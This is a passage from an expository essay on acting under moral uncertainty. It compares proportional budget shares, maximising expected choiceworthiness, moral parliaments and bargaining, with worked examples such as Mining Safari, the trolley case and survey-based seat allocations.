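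Their defence rests partly on intuitions about cases like Jane's. Lloyd considers whether these intuitions might reflect a bias. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. Splitting donations by credence could be a similar habit. Lloyd replies that his intuition about donations survives reflection much better than any intuition he has about dividing money in response to factual uncertainty.

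He also argues that the two kinds of uncertainty call for different treatment. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die will almost certainly do best in the long run by maximising expected value, because good and bad luck average out. Moral errors do not average out, because a theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every other choice of exactly the same type.

Lloyd's positive argument is an analogy with economics. A society has too few resources to satisfy everyone, and one solution is to give each person a fair share and let them trade. A morally uncertain person likewise has too few resources to satisfy every theory. But the analogy supports only starting with some division and then allowing trade. Markets can operate from any initial distribution, and nothing in the analogy shows that a theory's fair share equals its credence. One could instead give equal shares to every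 plausible theory, or larger shares to theories on which money matters more. The case for proportional shares therefore depends mostly on the intuition about Jane. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model is not much better supported, since it assumes that credences are the right exponents.

Proportional shares also ignore any difference in stakes between theories. If Jane moved her credence from one theory to another that ranked everything the same way but on which everything mattered a hundred times more, the shares would stay the same. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks comparisons between theories are impossible. Someone who thinks Susan can compare the two views about her chimpanzee patient will consider it a drawback.

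### Philanthropic budgets

Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that donors already give away billions of dollars in what appear to be proportional shares. Their example is Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion by November 2025, when it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025). It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

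The organisation calls its approach worldview diversification. A worldview here combines moral values with disputed beliefs about facts and methods. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* explains the plan by imagining each worldview as a different person who spends "their" funding on "their" goals, which is very close to the ownership model.

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy gave a hypothetical example to show why it did not want to judge everything by a single measure. In the example, campaigns against cages improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, while the best health charities need $500 to improve one year of human life. Even if a year of chicken life counts for only 0.5% as much as a year of human life, the campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar, so under a single measure they would get nearly all the money.

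In the update, Open Philanthropy planned to consider stakes as well as credence, giving somewhat more to worldviews on which more was at stake, as a compromise with maximising expected value. It expected to give at least half of the money to work on the long-term future. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", even if none of its main worldviews favoured that.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* sets out the organisation's current policy and names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The organisation generally divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one, but has no precise formula. It also gives reasons unrelated to fairness between theories, such as diminishing returns and the ability to change direction quickly. It thinks smaller donors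 can reasonably concentrate on one area, whereas the size of the budget makes no difference in the moral marketplace. The policy therefore supports proportional giving less directly than the comparison suggests.

Fixed budgets can also miss gains from trade. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that setting an amount for each cause every year implies inconsistent judgements about the causes' relative value. If one cause has unusually good opportunities this year and another will have them next year, both could do better by swapping part of their budgets across the two years. Sempere thinks trade between worldviews could probably fix this, but finding the improvements would take more work to estimate and compare what each cause achieves.

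## The case for a single weighted sum instead of a parliament

Sempere objects that fixed budgets imply inconsistent judgements about how much each cause is worth. This is one case of a broader objection to voting and bargaining, according to which a morally uncertain person should give each theory's scores a fixed weight and, in every decision, choose the option with the highest weighted total. MEC is such a rule, with weights that depend on her credences and on how she compares the theories' scales.

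### Moral doubt as ordinary doubt

The usual argument for MEC is an analogy with expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under factual uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues point out that people can be uncertain about many kinds of propositions, including necessary, contingent and biological ones. Nobody thinks each kind needs its own theory of choice, so making an exception for moral propositions would be arbitrary.

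Expected utility theory gives sensible advice about mathematical truths, even though they, unlike the weather, are not a matter of chance. Someone who has not worked out the 1,000th decimal digit of π should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is, although the digit could not have been different. One might object to applying the theory to moral truths because they are not a matter of chance either, but the same objection would rule out applying it to the digits of π.

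The book's other example is a woman who is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which capacities make a creature a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to refuse the chicken in one case and be free to eat it in the other. It could then be worth a great deal to her to find out which kind it was before ordering, which seems bizarre. Christian Tarsney, whom Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, thinks that treating the two kinds differently without need is "at least prima facie inelegant and undermotivated".

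The analogy does not by itself support MEC's risk neutrality. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if a risk-averse theory were right for factual uncertainty, a risk-averse version of MEC would be right for moral uncertainty.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the analogy fails because moral theories may have no common scale. A gambler can count every outcome in dollars, and a football coach can count every play in points. But absolutist deontology only divides acts into permitted and forbidden, while scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is hard to see what unit they could share, and without one there is no expected value to calculate. This is a good reply wherever theories can't be compared, and MacAskill and colleagues restrict the argument to theories that can. It is weaker in the chicken case, where both possibilities involve the same idea of how bad it is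 to eat a person.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A second argument for a weighted sum does not need a common scale. It rests on a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about how a society should combine its members' preferences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) trace the theorem's use for moral uncertainty to Beckstead's 2013 dissertation and to independent work by Stefan Riedener. Hänni and Popper use the theorem in their 2023 draft to test rival rules.

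In their version, each moral theory ranks lotteries over the possible outcomes in the way expected utility theory requires, and so does the uncertain person. The person also respects unanimity: if every theory considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does she. It follows that she must rank options by a sum

w₁c₁(a) + … + wₙcₙ(a),

in which the weights are fixed and none is negative.

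With two theories, a graph shows why. Each lottery is a point whose coordinates are its scores on the two theories. Unanimity means that lotteries at the same point are equally good. By the independence axiom, mixing two equally good lotteries gives one that is just as good, so equally good points lie on straight lines. The axiom also makes these lines parallel, and the weights determine their slope.

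The theorem requires that a single fixed set of weights could have led to all of a person's choices, but it doesn't restrict how she arrives at them. She may imagine delegates arguing, for example. The theorem also doesn't settle any single choice between two options on which the theories disagree, because some weights favour one option and some favour the other.

MEC meets this condition. So does variance voting if the person sets the scale once, but not if she recalculates it for every decision. MFT also meets it, by giving the favourite theory a weight of 1 and the others 0. Beckstead and Thomas use a stricter version of unanimity, which requires the person to prefer an option that is better on one theory and at least as good on all the rest. Every weight must then be positive, so MFT fails.

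### How bargaining changes the weights

The Nash bargaining solution fails even the weaker test. Hänni and Popper give an example with two decisions and two theories. The theories have equal credence, and both score 0 if they do not agree. Each pair of numbers gives the scores on the first and second theory.

| Decision | First theory's favourite | Second theory's favourite | Nash solution | Weights that make it optimal |
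|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Fair coin: (0.5, 0.5) | Equal |
| Two | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | Fair coin: (1, 0.5) | Double weight on the second theory |

In the first decision, a person who gave either theory more weight would choose the option that scores highest on that theory, so she would accept a coin toss only if the weights were equal. In the second decision, the first theory has twice as much at stake, so she would accept a coin toss only if each point on the second theory counted double. In general, the Nash solution implicitly weights each theory in proportion to its credence divided by its gain from the agreement. When a decision matters twice as much on one theory, the rule halves the weight of that theory's scores, so the higher stakes make no difference.

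Two bargains that look reasonable separately can together be worse, by both theories' scores, than another available choice. Suppose the person faces both decisions and each theory's scores add up across them. Tossing a coin each time gives her an expected total of (1.5, 1). If she instead follows the second theory in the first decision and the first theory in the second, the total is (2, 1), which is better on the first theory and no worse on the second. If she follows the second theory in the first decision and gives the first theory's best option a 90% chance in the second, the expected total is (1.8, 1.1), which is better on both.

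A sum with fixed positive weights never selects a plan if another is better on one theory and no worse on the other, because the better plan has a higher total. With weights of 1 and 1.5, for example, the person follows the second theory in the first decision and the first theory in the second decision, and gets (2, 1) without any negotiation.

The theorem also conflicts with proportional giving. With the scores used earlier, Jane's 60–40 split between deworming and soup kitchens could maximize a weighted sum only if the two theories had equal weights, and then every other split would score just as well. Kaczmarek and colleagues see the conflict between MEC and proportional giving as a reason to doubt that moral uncertainty works like factual uncertainty.

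### Keeping a parliament despite the theorem

One can resist both the analogy and the theorem by denying that a morally uncertain person is looking for a good gamble. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it more attractive to look for the best compromise between theories, and they quote MacAskill himself describing the problem that way in 2016. If they are right, the person's choices need not obey expected utility theory. The Nash solution violates only the premise about the person's own ranking, and only because it violates independence.

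Fairness can give people a good reason to violate independence. Two friends who both want the last concert ticket may think it better to toss a coin than to give the ticket to either of them outright, even if neither deserves it more. But if Sepielli is right that nobody can be unfair to a theory, it is unclear why a coin toss between theories would be better than simply choosing. An interest in compromise does not justify the two coin tosses above either, because they total (1.5, 1), and (1.8, 1.1) is better according to both theories. To avoid this loss, the theories have to bargain over both decisions together, in which case the Nash solution is (2, 1).

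A defender of the parliament can also accept the theorem but reply that it does not specify the weights. In any single bargain, the Nash solution maximizes a weighted sum for some set of weights. A person could therefore convene her parliament once, have it bargain over every decision she expects to face, and use the implied weights from then on, though this leaves open how the weights should change with new evidence. Supporters of MEC also need a way to choose their weights. As Hänni and Popper note, any set of weights can count as a version of MEC if we can freely choose the exchange rates between theories. Harsanyi's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer MEC to a parliament that meets only once.

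This seems the best answer to the theorem, but it gives up much of what made a parliament attractive. Once the weights are fixed, the person only adds up scores, and the delegates can no longer object. An unlikely theory with enormous stakes can therefore dominate a decision that the delegates did not foresee, as it can under MEC.

### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas argue that any way of avoiding such results has serious costs. They imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a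 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

Every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or intransitivity. A reckless ranking favours giving up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. A timid ranking at some point allows a person to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a possible gain to avoid a very slight drop in its probability. An intransitive ranking places A above B and B above C, but not A above C. If each trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the ranking is reckless.

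Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity, though it sounds sensible, requires extreme caution in some cases and can make the best action depend on events in remote parts of the universe that nobody can affect. Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinite rewards. In one of their examples, people in the distant future are almost certain that infinite value is unattainable. If they are reckless, they will probably still spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building an excellent but finite society.

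Supporters of MEC can use this trilemma to argue that fanaticism is not a special defect of their rule, since the alternatives are also hard to accept. But the trilemma is also a problem for them, because on the stricter version of Harsanyi's theorem, every theory in which a person has any credence gets a positive weight. If one of those theories is reckless, its scores have no upper limit, so the weighted sum normally has none either. Someone who is 99.9% sure of a timid theory must therefore still be reckless. Beckstead and Thomas reach this result without comparing the theories' scales, and acknowledge that one could treat it as an objection to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty.

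A parliament comes close to timidity. When there is nothing to trade, a theory with 49 of 100 delegates loses the vote however high its stakes are, but would win with two more delegates. Whether this is a fault depends on whether theories have a common scale. Without one, there is no fact about which theory has more at stake, so the parliament is not giving up a larger good for a smaller one. Denying a common scale is therefore a reply to the trilemma as well as to the analogy, but only where the stakes being compared belong to different theories. Each theory must still rank gambles by its own standards, and if a reckless theory controls 60% of a budget, that whole share may go to long shots. The problem is worse for a parliament that meets once to fix the weights, because any positive weight on a reckless theory makes the sum reckless.

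The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) that people may sometimes set decision theory aside without being irrational, as humans did for almost all of their history. If so, the trilemma and the theorem lose some of their authority, since both apply formal rules to values of any size. But the person with the ticket still has to stop at one of the devil's trades, and being allowed to ignore decision theory does not help her choose which one.

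### Following one theory after all

Defenders of My Favourite Theory reject both the weighted sum and the parliament. Gustafsson and Torpman think there is no reasonable exchange rate between theories such as average and total utilitarianism, so it makes no sense to say that more is at stake on one theory than on another. They also reject My Favourite Option because, like majority voting, it can lead to cycles. Following a single theory avoids both problems.

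In Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, one of the rule's two defenders argued against it. His example involves someone with equal credence in two theories who is about to read a new argument in favour of one of them. She does not yet know which. Suppose it will raise her credence in that theory to 60%. She will then choose between a safe option, which scores 4 on both theories, and a risky one, which scores 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other. Under MFT she takes the risky option whichever way the argument goes. But if the first theory is true, the chance that the argument supports it is 60%, so on that theory her plan has an expected score of

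0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4,

and the same is true of the second. The safe option would have scored 4 on either theory. MFT thus leads her to follow a plan that she knows in advance is worse on every theory she takes seriously.

My Favourite Option, the Borda count, and variance voting give the same result if she applies them to each choice separately. Nash bargaining with a worst-case disagreement point does only slightly better. It gives the risky option a 60% chance, for an expected score of 3.64. MEC recommends the safe option if the scores are on a common scale.

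Gustafsson concludes that any rule that avoids such losses must either compare theories or let a choice depend on options that are no longer available. A person could do the second by setting the scale for the whole sequence at the start and sticking to it. But he sees no reason why the scale she sets at the start should take priority over one she could set later, when she knows more. The same problem arises for a parliament that meets only once.

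## When theories must decide together and when they can act apart

Someone who rejects the single weighted sum and keeps some kind of parliament still has to decide what her credences should determine. They could set how many votes each theory gets on one policy for her as a whole, or what share of her resources is used as each theory recommends. She need not choose the same option for every decision.

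Lloyd distinguishes conflicts between theories that come from scarcity from those that come from a clash over conduct itself. A surgeon who has some credence in utilitarianism and some in a theory of duty may wonder whether to kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. If she had plenty of donated organs, killing the patient would be wrong under both theories. But if one person wants to gossip about someone who wants him to keep quiet, only one of them can get their way, however rich they both are. Ownership seems better suited to conflicts over scarcity, but even those can involve choices that can't be divided, since the surgeon must either kill the patient or not.

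### What makes a choice divisible

Splitting Jane's donations between deworming and soup kitchens works well because each charity does good roughly in proportion to the money it receives, and neither affects the other's results.

The first condition can fail even when the resource is easy to divide, because whether a choice is divisible depends partly on the theories. Plant describes a diner with 40% credence in a theory on which eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% in one that permits it. She could order a plate that is part meat and part salad. Plant thinks this is a poor compromise, since it is still much worse than a salad on the first theory and barely better on the second. But if the first theory counts animal suffering, half the meat may be about half as bad, whereas if it forbids eating meat at all, a smaller portion breaks the rule just as a large one does.

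Plant also rejects a lottery between the two meals, because a lottery ignores the stakes. He prefers a trade over time, in which the diner orders the salad and the permissive theory gets something in return later, such as more charity work. The stronger theory could overpower the weaker one and order the meat, but Plant expects it to hold back, because the weaker theory would otherwise refuse to cooperate when the stronger one needed its resources.

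The second condition fails when one theory's spending undoes another's, as the fertility and contraception initiatives do. It also fails, less obviously, when several theories value the same project but none values it enough to pay for it alone. Suppose n theories own equal shares of a budget. If the whole budget went to a theory's favourite project, that theory would score it 1. It would score a shared project m and the other theories' favourites 0. If each theory funds its own favourite, each scores 1/n. If all fund the shared project, each scores m. Agreement therefore pays whenever

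m > 1/n,

which is a half for two theories and a tenth for ten. If the favourites also do harm on the other theories, the threshold is lower. Fertility and contraception cancel out completely, so with equal shares the threshold is zero, and malaria nets win although each theory values them only 0.3 times as much as its favourite.

This qualifies Plant's advice to split the money whenever theories have unrelated priorities. Even if two theories favour projects that don't interfere with each other, both may do better by jointly funding a third. Splitting is best only if no third project is good enough by both theories' standards.

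Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to large societies. In its example, a million people each value a private project a thousand times as much as one they all care about. If everyone switches to the shared project, each person gets a thousand times as much value as before. But each would do better still if everyone else switched and she did not. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, while one that requires only 90% tempts people to let others contribute.

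Imaginary representatives largely avoid this difficulty. The person imagining them knows exactly what each one wants, so none refuses unpredictably. Under the Nash formula, if one refuses, they all return to their separate shares, so none can benefit from the shared project without contributing to it. Contracts between these representatives should therefore be enough to fund whatever their theories jointly value.

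### Mining Safari

Sometimes partial action is the worst option for everyone. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' Mining Safari case, a flood threatens ten giraffes in Shaft A of a quarry and twenty canaries in Shaft B. A person can completely block one shaft, which saves the animals inside it and drowns those in the other. If she blocks neither, some of each survive. If she partly blocks both, debris washes in and kills them all. She has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

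| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 15 | 7.5 |

(In the story, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive if she blocks neither shaft, which would make the scores 18 and 9. The paper's table has 16 and 8, and the argument works with either pair.)

If she divides her bricks in proportion to credence, Singer's representative uses half of them on Shaft B and Kagan's uses half on Shaft A. Every animal dies, which is the worst result on both views.

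Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat this as a choice between separate options, and give the representatives lottery tickets instead of bricks. Each representative's chance of deciding for the whole person equals the credence in its theory, and the representatives may sign contracts before the draw. Without a contract, Singer's representative expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, and Kagan's expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If both promise to leave both shafts open whoever wins, Singer's gets 16 and Kagan's gets 8. Both gain, so they sign, and the person leaves the shafts open.

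Dividing lottery tickets rather than bricks also keeps each theory's influence in line with its credence. Suppose that even a few bricks in the second shaft would cause the disaster. A theory with 1% credence could then bring it about, so both theories would score 0 without a deal, whatever their credences. Under the plain Nash formula that Kaczmarek and colleagues use, even someone 99% sure of Singer's view would then have to block neither shaft. With lottery tickets, the same formula would have her block Shaft B with a probability of about 98%.

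At less extreme credences, the representatives make partial deals. If the person has 70% credence in Singer's view, the lottery without a contract is worth 17 to Singer's representative and 6.5 to Kagan's. An outright agreement to block neither would be worth only 16 to Singer's representative, so it refuses. The Nash solution is a 62.5% chance of blocking neither and a 37.5% chance of blocking B, which is worth more to both, at 17.5 and 6.875.

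The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* explains why such deals are usually available. Unless two sets of values are complete opposites, there will tend to be some compromise that both sides prefer to a winner-takes-all contest. In Mining Safari, the views differ on which shaft to block, but more survivors are better under each of them.

### Trolley

In the trolley case, a person has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push a man into the trolley's path to save two strangers, and 90% in one on which doing so violates his rights. The theories' representatives have nothing to trade, because one wants the probability of a push to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible. Adding a half-measure doesn't help. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine dangling the man's legs over the track, which would save one stranger and leave him alive but,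 on the second theory, would still violate his rights.

They offer two ways to apply the ownership model here. In the first, the lottery is binding, so the person has a 10% chance of pushing the man. In the second, she works out what the representatives would agree to and takes the option most likely to result, so she does not push him. If two options are tied for most likely, she may choose either. In Mining Safari at 70% credence, she draws lots between blocking neither shaft and blocking B under the first version, and blocks neither under the second.

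The paper leaves the choice open because its authors disagree about randomising. The objection to randomising is strong in this case, because if the draw went against the man, it would be appropriate to kill him even though the person deciding was 90% sure that this was gravely wrong. The second version, which takes the most probable option, has a problem when similar choices recur. Suppose a donor with 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another has ten equal grants to award, none of which she can split. Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each. On average, six would then go to the first theory, and if there were 1,000 smaller grants, between 570 and 630 would go to it about 95% of the time. As the grants get smaller, the result approaches a proportional division. But if the donor takes the most probable option each time, every grant goes to the first theory, however small the grants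 are.

She can avoid this by treating the ten grants as one choice and asking only how many go to each theory. The most likely number for the first theory is six. It seems best to treat a series of small, similar choices as a budget, and to pick the most probable option only in isolated choices like the trolley case. A binding lottery is then rarely needed.

Votes and shares are nearly equivalent for isolated choices, so the dispute between them is mainly about resources that can be divided. In an isolated choice, a representative with a lottery ticket is in the same position as a bloc of Newberry and Ord's delegates, who bargain as if a lottery would decide. If the person then takes the most probable option, she does what their parliament would recommend.

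### Putting a budget to the vote

With a divisible budget, voting can go badly wrong. If the theories of Lloyd's banker vote on her donations each year, global health gets everything every year with its 60% of the votes. The theory that favours future generations agrees with its rival about everything else, so it has nothing to trade and gets nothing, as it would under My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option. If it instead owns a share of the budget, it always has 40% to spend.

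Newberry and Ord allow delegates to propose new options, so a delegate could propose splitting the money. Whether the proposal passes depends on how each theory values additional donations. If each theory's score rises linearly with the money its cause receives, a 60–40 split is worth as much to each side as the imagined lottery, so neither has a reason to prefer the split. If each score rises with the square root of the money, the lottery is worth 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other, while the split is worth √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63. The delegates would then agree to divide the budget. But any division that gives global health between 36% and 84% is better for both sides than the lottery, so the smaller theory might get as little as 16%. Its protection also depends on the larger theory's delegates wrongly believing that they could lose.

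Shares are more reliable, but they guarantee a theory only money, not results. If a theory's share is 20% of the budget and the other 80% goes to a project that is harmful by that theory's standards, the outcome may still be worse by those standards than if the person had done nothing.

Other kinds of vote serve minority views better. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* is an online simulation in which delegates for different worldviews divide a budget among hypothetical projects. One run used a parliament loosely based on a survey of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. My Favourite Theory put the money into reducing global catastrophic risks, MEC divided it between shrimp welfare and AI projects, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting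 spread it widely, as did the moral marketplace and Nash bargaining, which spread it most. Rethink Priorities set the scores for worldviews and projects by judgement and found it hard to agree on them, so the exact portfolios shouldn't be given much weight. Still, the comparison suggests that a vote need not concentrate a budget if delegates can approve whole allocations, including mixed ones.

### Matching the method to the choice

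These cases favour different methods depending on how a choice divides and whether the theories have anything to trade.

| Feature of the choice | Example | Method it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The resource divides, the projects don't interfere, and no third project is good enough on every theory | Deworming and soup kitchens | Separate shares |
| One theory's spending undoes another's | Fertility and contraception | Shares, with a binding contract |
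| Several theories value a project that none would fund alone | The shared project above | Shares, with a contract that all must sign |
| Partial action is ruinous, but a compromise exists | Mining Safari | A joint decision, with bargaining power set by credence |
| The choice is isolated and indivisible, and the theories are directly opposed | Trolley | The option with the most credence behind it |

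Forethought proposes a mixed arrangement for societies of the far future. Resources would be spread widely among individuals, but a government could tax everyone to fund shared goods that people voted for. In a moral parliament, the equivalent would be for each theory to control its own share of resources and vote only on matters that affect all the theories.

Forethought acknowledges that such a system can tax minorities for goods they do not care about while leaving the goods they value unfunded. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority could also vote to ban what a minority values most. It compares this to most rich countries' bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best goods money can buy.

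The case for adding votes to shares is weaker when the theories all belong to one person, because their representatives can be held to contracts that real people would evade. It would also be hard to say which matters affect every theory, since each representative cares how the others spend their shares, and on many theories any money spent on a lesser cause is a loss. If such losses counted as spillovers, the whole budget would be open to a vote again, and the theory with 40% could lose everything. The joint vote would have to cover only cases where one theory's project changes what another's achieves, not those where a representative merely wishes the money had been spent elsewhere.

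## Whose credences should set the shares

In the cases so far, the decision-maker's credences set the seats or budget shares. But foundations and governments also have to act when the people involved disagree about ethics, and even a single donor may doubt that her own opinions are the best guide.

### Five possible sources

The decision-maker's own credences are the natural starting point. If what a person ought to do depends on her beliefs, nobody else's beliefs can take their place. Her credences can reflect other people's opinions, since a sensible person takes those into account. But her credences may be bad. The father in Harman's example would have to give ten delegates out of 100 to the view that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong.

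One could instead use the credences of moral philosophers, who know the arguments better than most people. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields on eight issues, such as giving to charity and answering students' emails. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues but did not behave significantly better on any of them. This is weak evidence against their theories, because people can know what is right and not do it. A more direct objection is that philosophers rarely treat one another as authorities. LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) presents a paper by Lewis Ross, who calls them "notoriously sceptical" about deferring to each other.

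The case for using the affected public's credences is that the public has to live with the decision and often pays for it. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, the economists Layard and Oparina (2026) argue that science cannot settle how much priority to give the least happy, but political decisions should take account of what the public thinks. In their representative survey of 2,068 people in the UK, the median respondent thought that raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 out of 10 was about twice as valuable as raising someone else's from 9 to 10. That lies between Jeremy Bentham's view, on which the two improvements count equally, and John Rawls's, on which only the worst-off person matters.

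Another option is to count how many people hold each view, without asking how probable they find it. This measures support rather than credence. It treats everyone equally, and nobody has to decide whose beliefs are rational.

The last candidate is the credences people would have after ideal reflection, with full information and no errors of reasoning. This would remove confusion, which can substantially affect people's answers. Among Layard and Oparina's respondents, the 21% who said the questions made no sense to them gave no extra weight to the least satisfied. According to the fitted curve for the 27% who said the questions made complete sense, a rise in satisfaction from 2 to 3 was worth about 2.5 times as much as a rise from 9 to 10.

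However, nobody knows which credences ideal reflection would produce, so a person who must decide now can only use her best guess. If she is consistent, that guess will match her present credences. If she expected reflection to raise her credence in a theory from 40% to an average of 60%, she would already have reason to raise it to 60%.

### Seats for philosophers and for the public

According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, philosophers are divided fairly evenly among three families of ethical theory. Consequentialism judges acts by their results, deontology by duties and rights, and virtue ethics by the character they express. Respondents could choose more than one family, so their answers can be turned into 100 parliamentary seats in two ways.

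| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Seats | Chose only this one | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.05% | 32 | 19.70% | 30 |
| Consequentialism | 30.56% | 31 | 21.42% | 32 |
| Virtue ethics | 36.99% | 37 | 25.04% | 38 |

Excluding respondents who chose several theories puts consequentialism ahead of deontology. It also leaves out a third of the 1,741 respondents, who either chose several theories or gave some other answer.

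*Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024) provides a rough comparison for people outside philosophy. Experimental subjects played six games in which consequences conflicted with moral principles, and 20% to 44% of their choices were non-consequentialist, depending on the game. We can compare these results with the philosophers' theories and with their answers to two trolley cases, diverting the trolley from five people to one and pushing a man off a footbridge to save five.

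| Source of the seats | Consequentialist | Non-consequentialist |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers' choice of theory | 32 | 68 |
| Subjects' choices in the six games | 56 to 80 | 20 to 44 |
| Philosophers on diverting the trolley | 83 | 17 |
| Philosophers on pushing the man | 28 | 72 |

Suppose a foundation could do more good by breaking a promise, and every delegate voted with their bloc. The parliament based on philosophers' theories would refuse by 68 votes to 32, while the one based on the games would agree by at least 56 to 44. If the foundation instead divided £1 million between the blocs, the consequentialists would get £320,000 in the first parliament and between £560,000 and £800,000 in the second.

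This comparison does not show that the public is more consequentialist than philosophers, because the subjects came from a university pool and the games measured choices, not beliefs about theories. In the last two rows, the same philosophers would give consequentialism 83 seats or 28, depending on the trolley case. That gap is larger than the one between their choice of theory and any of the games. Anyone using a survey to allocate seats would therefore need to specify what it measures as carefully as who takes it.

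It may also be wrong to assume that each person belongs to one camp. Bénabou and colleagues found no stable types. How a subject behaved in the trolley game, for example, did not predict what they did in the other conflicts between ends and means. *Legality and the Ethical Frameworks of U.S. Workers* (Dinkel and Lingwall 2026) surveyed almost 1,000 people about decisions at work. When asked directly, respondents rated company values such as fairness well above utilitarian, deontological or profit-seeking reasons. When they chose between randomly generated sets of reasons, all four kinds influenced their choices, and values no longer had a clear lead. This fits the model in *Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine 2018), in which people judge the agent's character, the deed and the consequences all at once. If the model is right, an ordinary person combines several of the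 views that a moral parliament would assign to separate delegates.

### Evidence and claims to a say

The PhilPapers figures measure support for each theory, not credence in it. Suppose 100 people each have 60% credence in theory A and 40% in theory B. Allocating 100 seats by each person's favourite theory gives A all of them, while allocating them by average credence gives A 60.

Support can also understate the evidence for a theory. Suppose that 1,000 people judge independently which of two theories is true, and that each has a 51% chance of being right. If 520 choose A and 480 choose B, the odds in favour of A are

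(0.51/0.49)^(520 − 480) ≈ 5 to 1.

Someone who began with equal credences should then be about 83% sure of A, even though only 52% of people support it. In reality, people learn from the same teachers and books, so their judgements are far from independent and the evidence is much weaker. But the example shows why the share of people who hold a view need not equal the credence it deserves.

Credence measures how strong the evidence for a view is, while support measures how many people can claim a say on its behalf. In one person's moral parliament, only the evidence should matter. If she finds a decisive objection to a theory, its delegates should lose their seats, however many people still believe it. In a parliament that represents a society, a theory's believers keep their claim to a say even if everyone else is sure they are wrong. Unlike theories, people can also complain of unfair treatment,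 so there is a stronger reason to guarantee them a minimum share.

A drawback of setting shares by counting supporters is that animals and people not yet born hold no moral theories, so they get no seats of their own. Their representation depends on how many living people care about them. If one person's credences set the shares instead, a theory that fully counts animals and future people could get a large share even if few others accept it.

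### Justifying laws to people who disagree

Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, ask whether moral uncertainty supports public reason liberalism, the view that a government may enforce only those laws that it can justify to every reasonable person. A government has no obvious credences of its own, so they describe three ways to apply moral uncertainty to it. One can address a particular person and use her actual credences, start from the credences it is rational to have, or treat a society's beliefs as collective credences. The last option requires deciding whose beliefs to include and how to combine them. Barrett and Schmidt leave that decision open and do not choose among the three options.

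The simplest argument for enforcing only laws that no reasonable person rejects assumes that, for every law, at least one reasonable person is right about whether it is justified. A government that followed this rule would then never enforce an unjustified law. Barrett and Schmidt reply that the government would also fail to enforce many justified laws, and that the argument ignores how serious each kind of mistake would be.

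They find better support for the rule in the possibilities that coercion needs special justification and that public reason liberals are right. The rule is also more plausible if a law only has to be tolerable to everyone. In their example, two reasonable people each favour a law that the other considers disastrous. Both think that having no law would be disastrous and that a third law would be OK. Only the third law is tolerable to both, and MEC would probably favour it too if one had equal credence in the two people's views.

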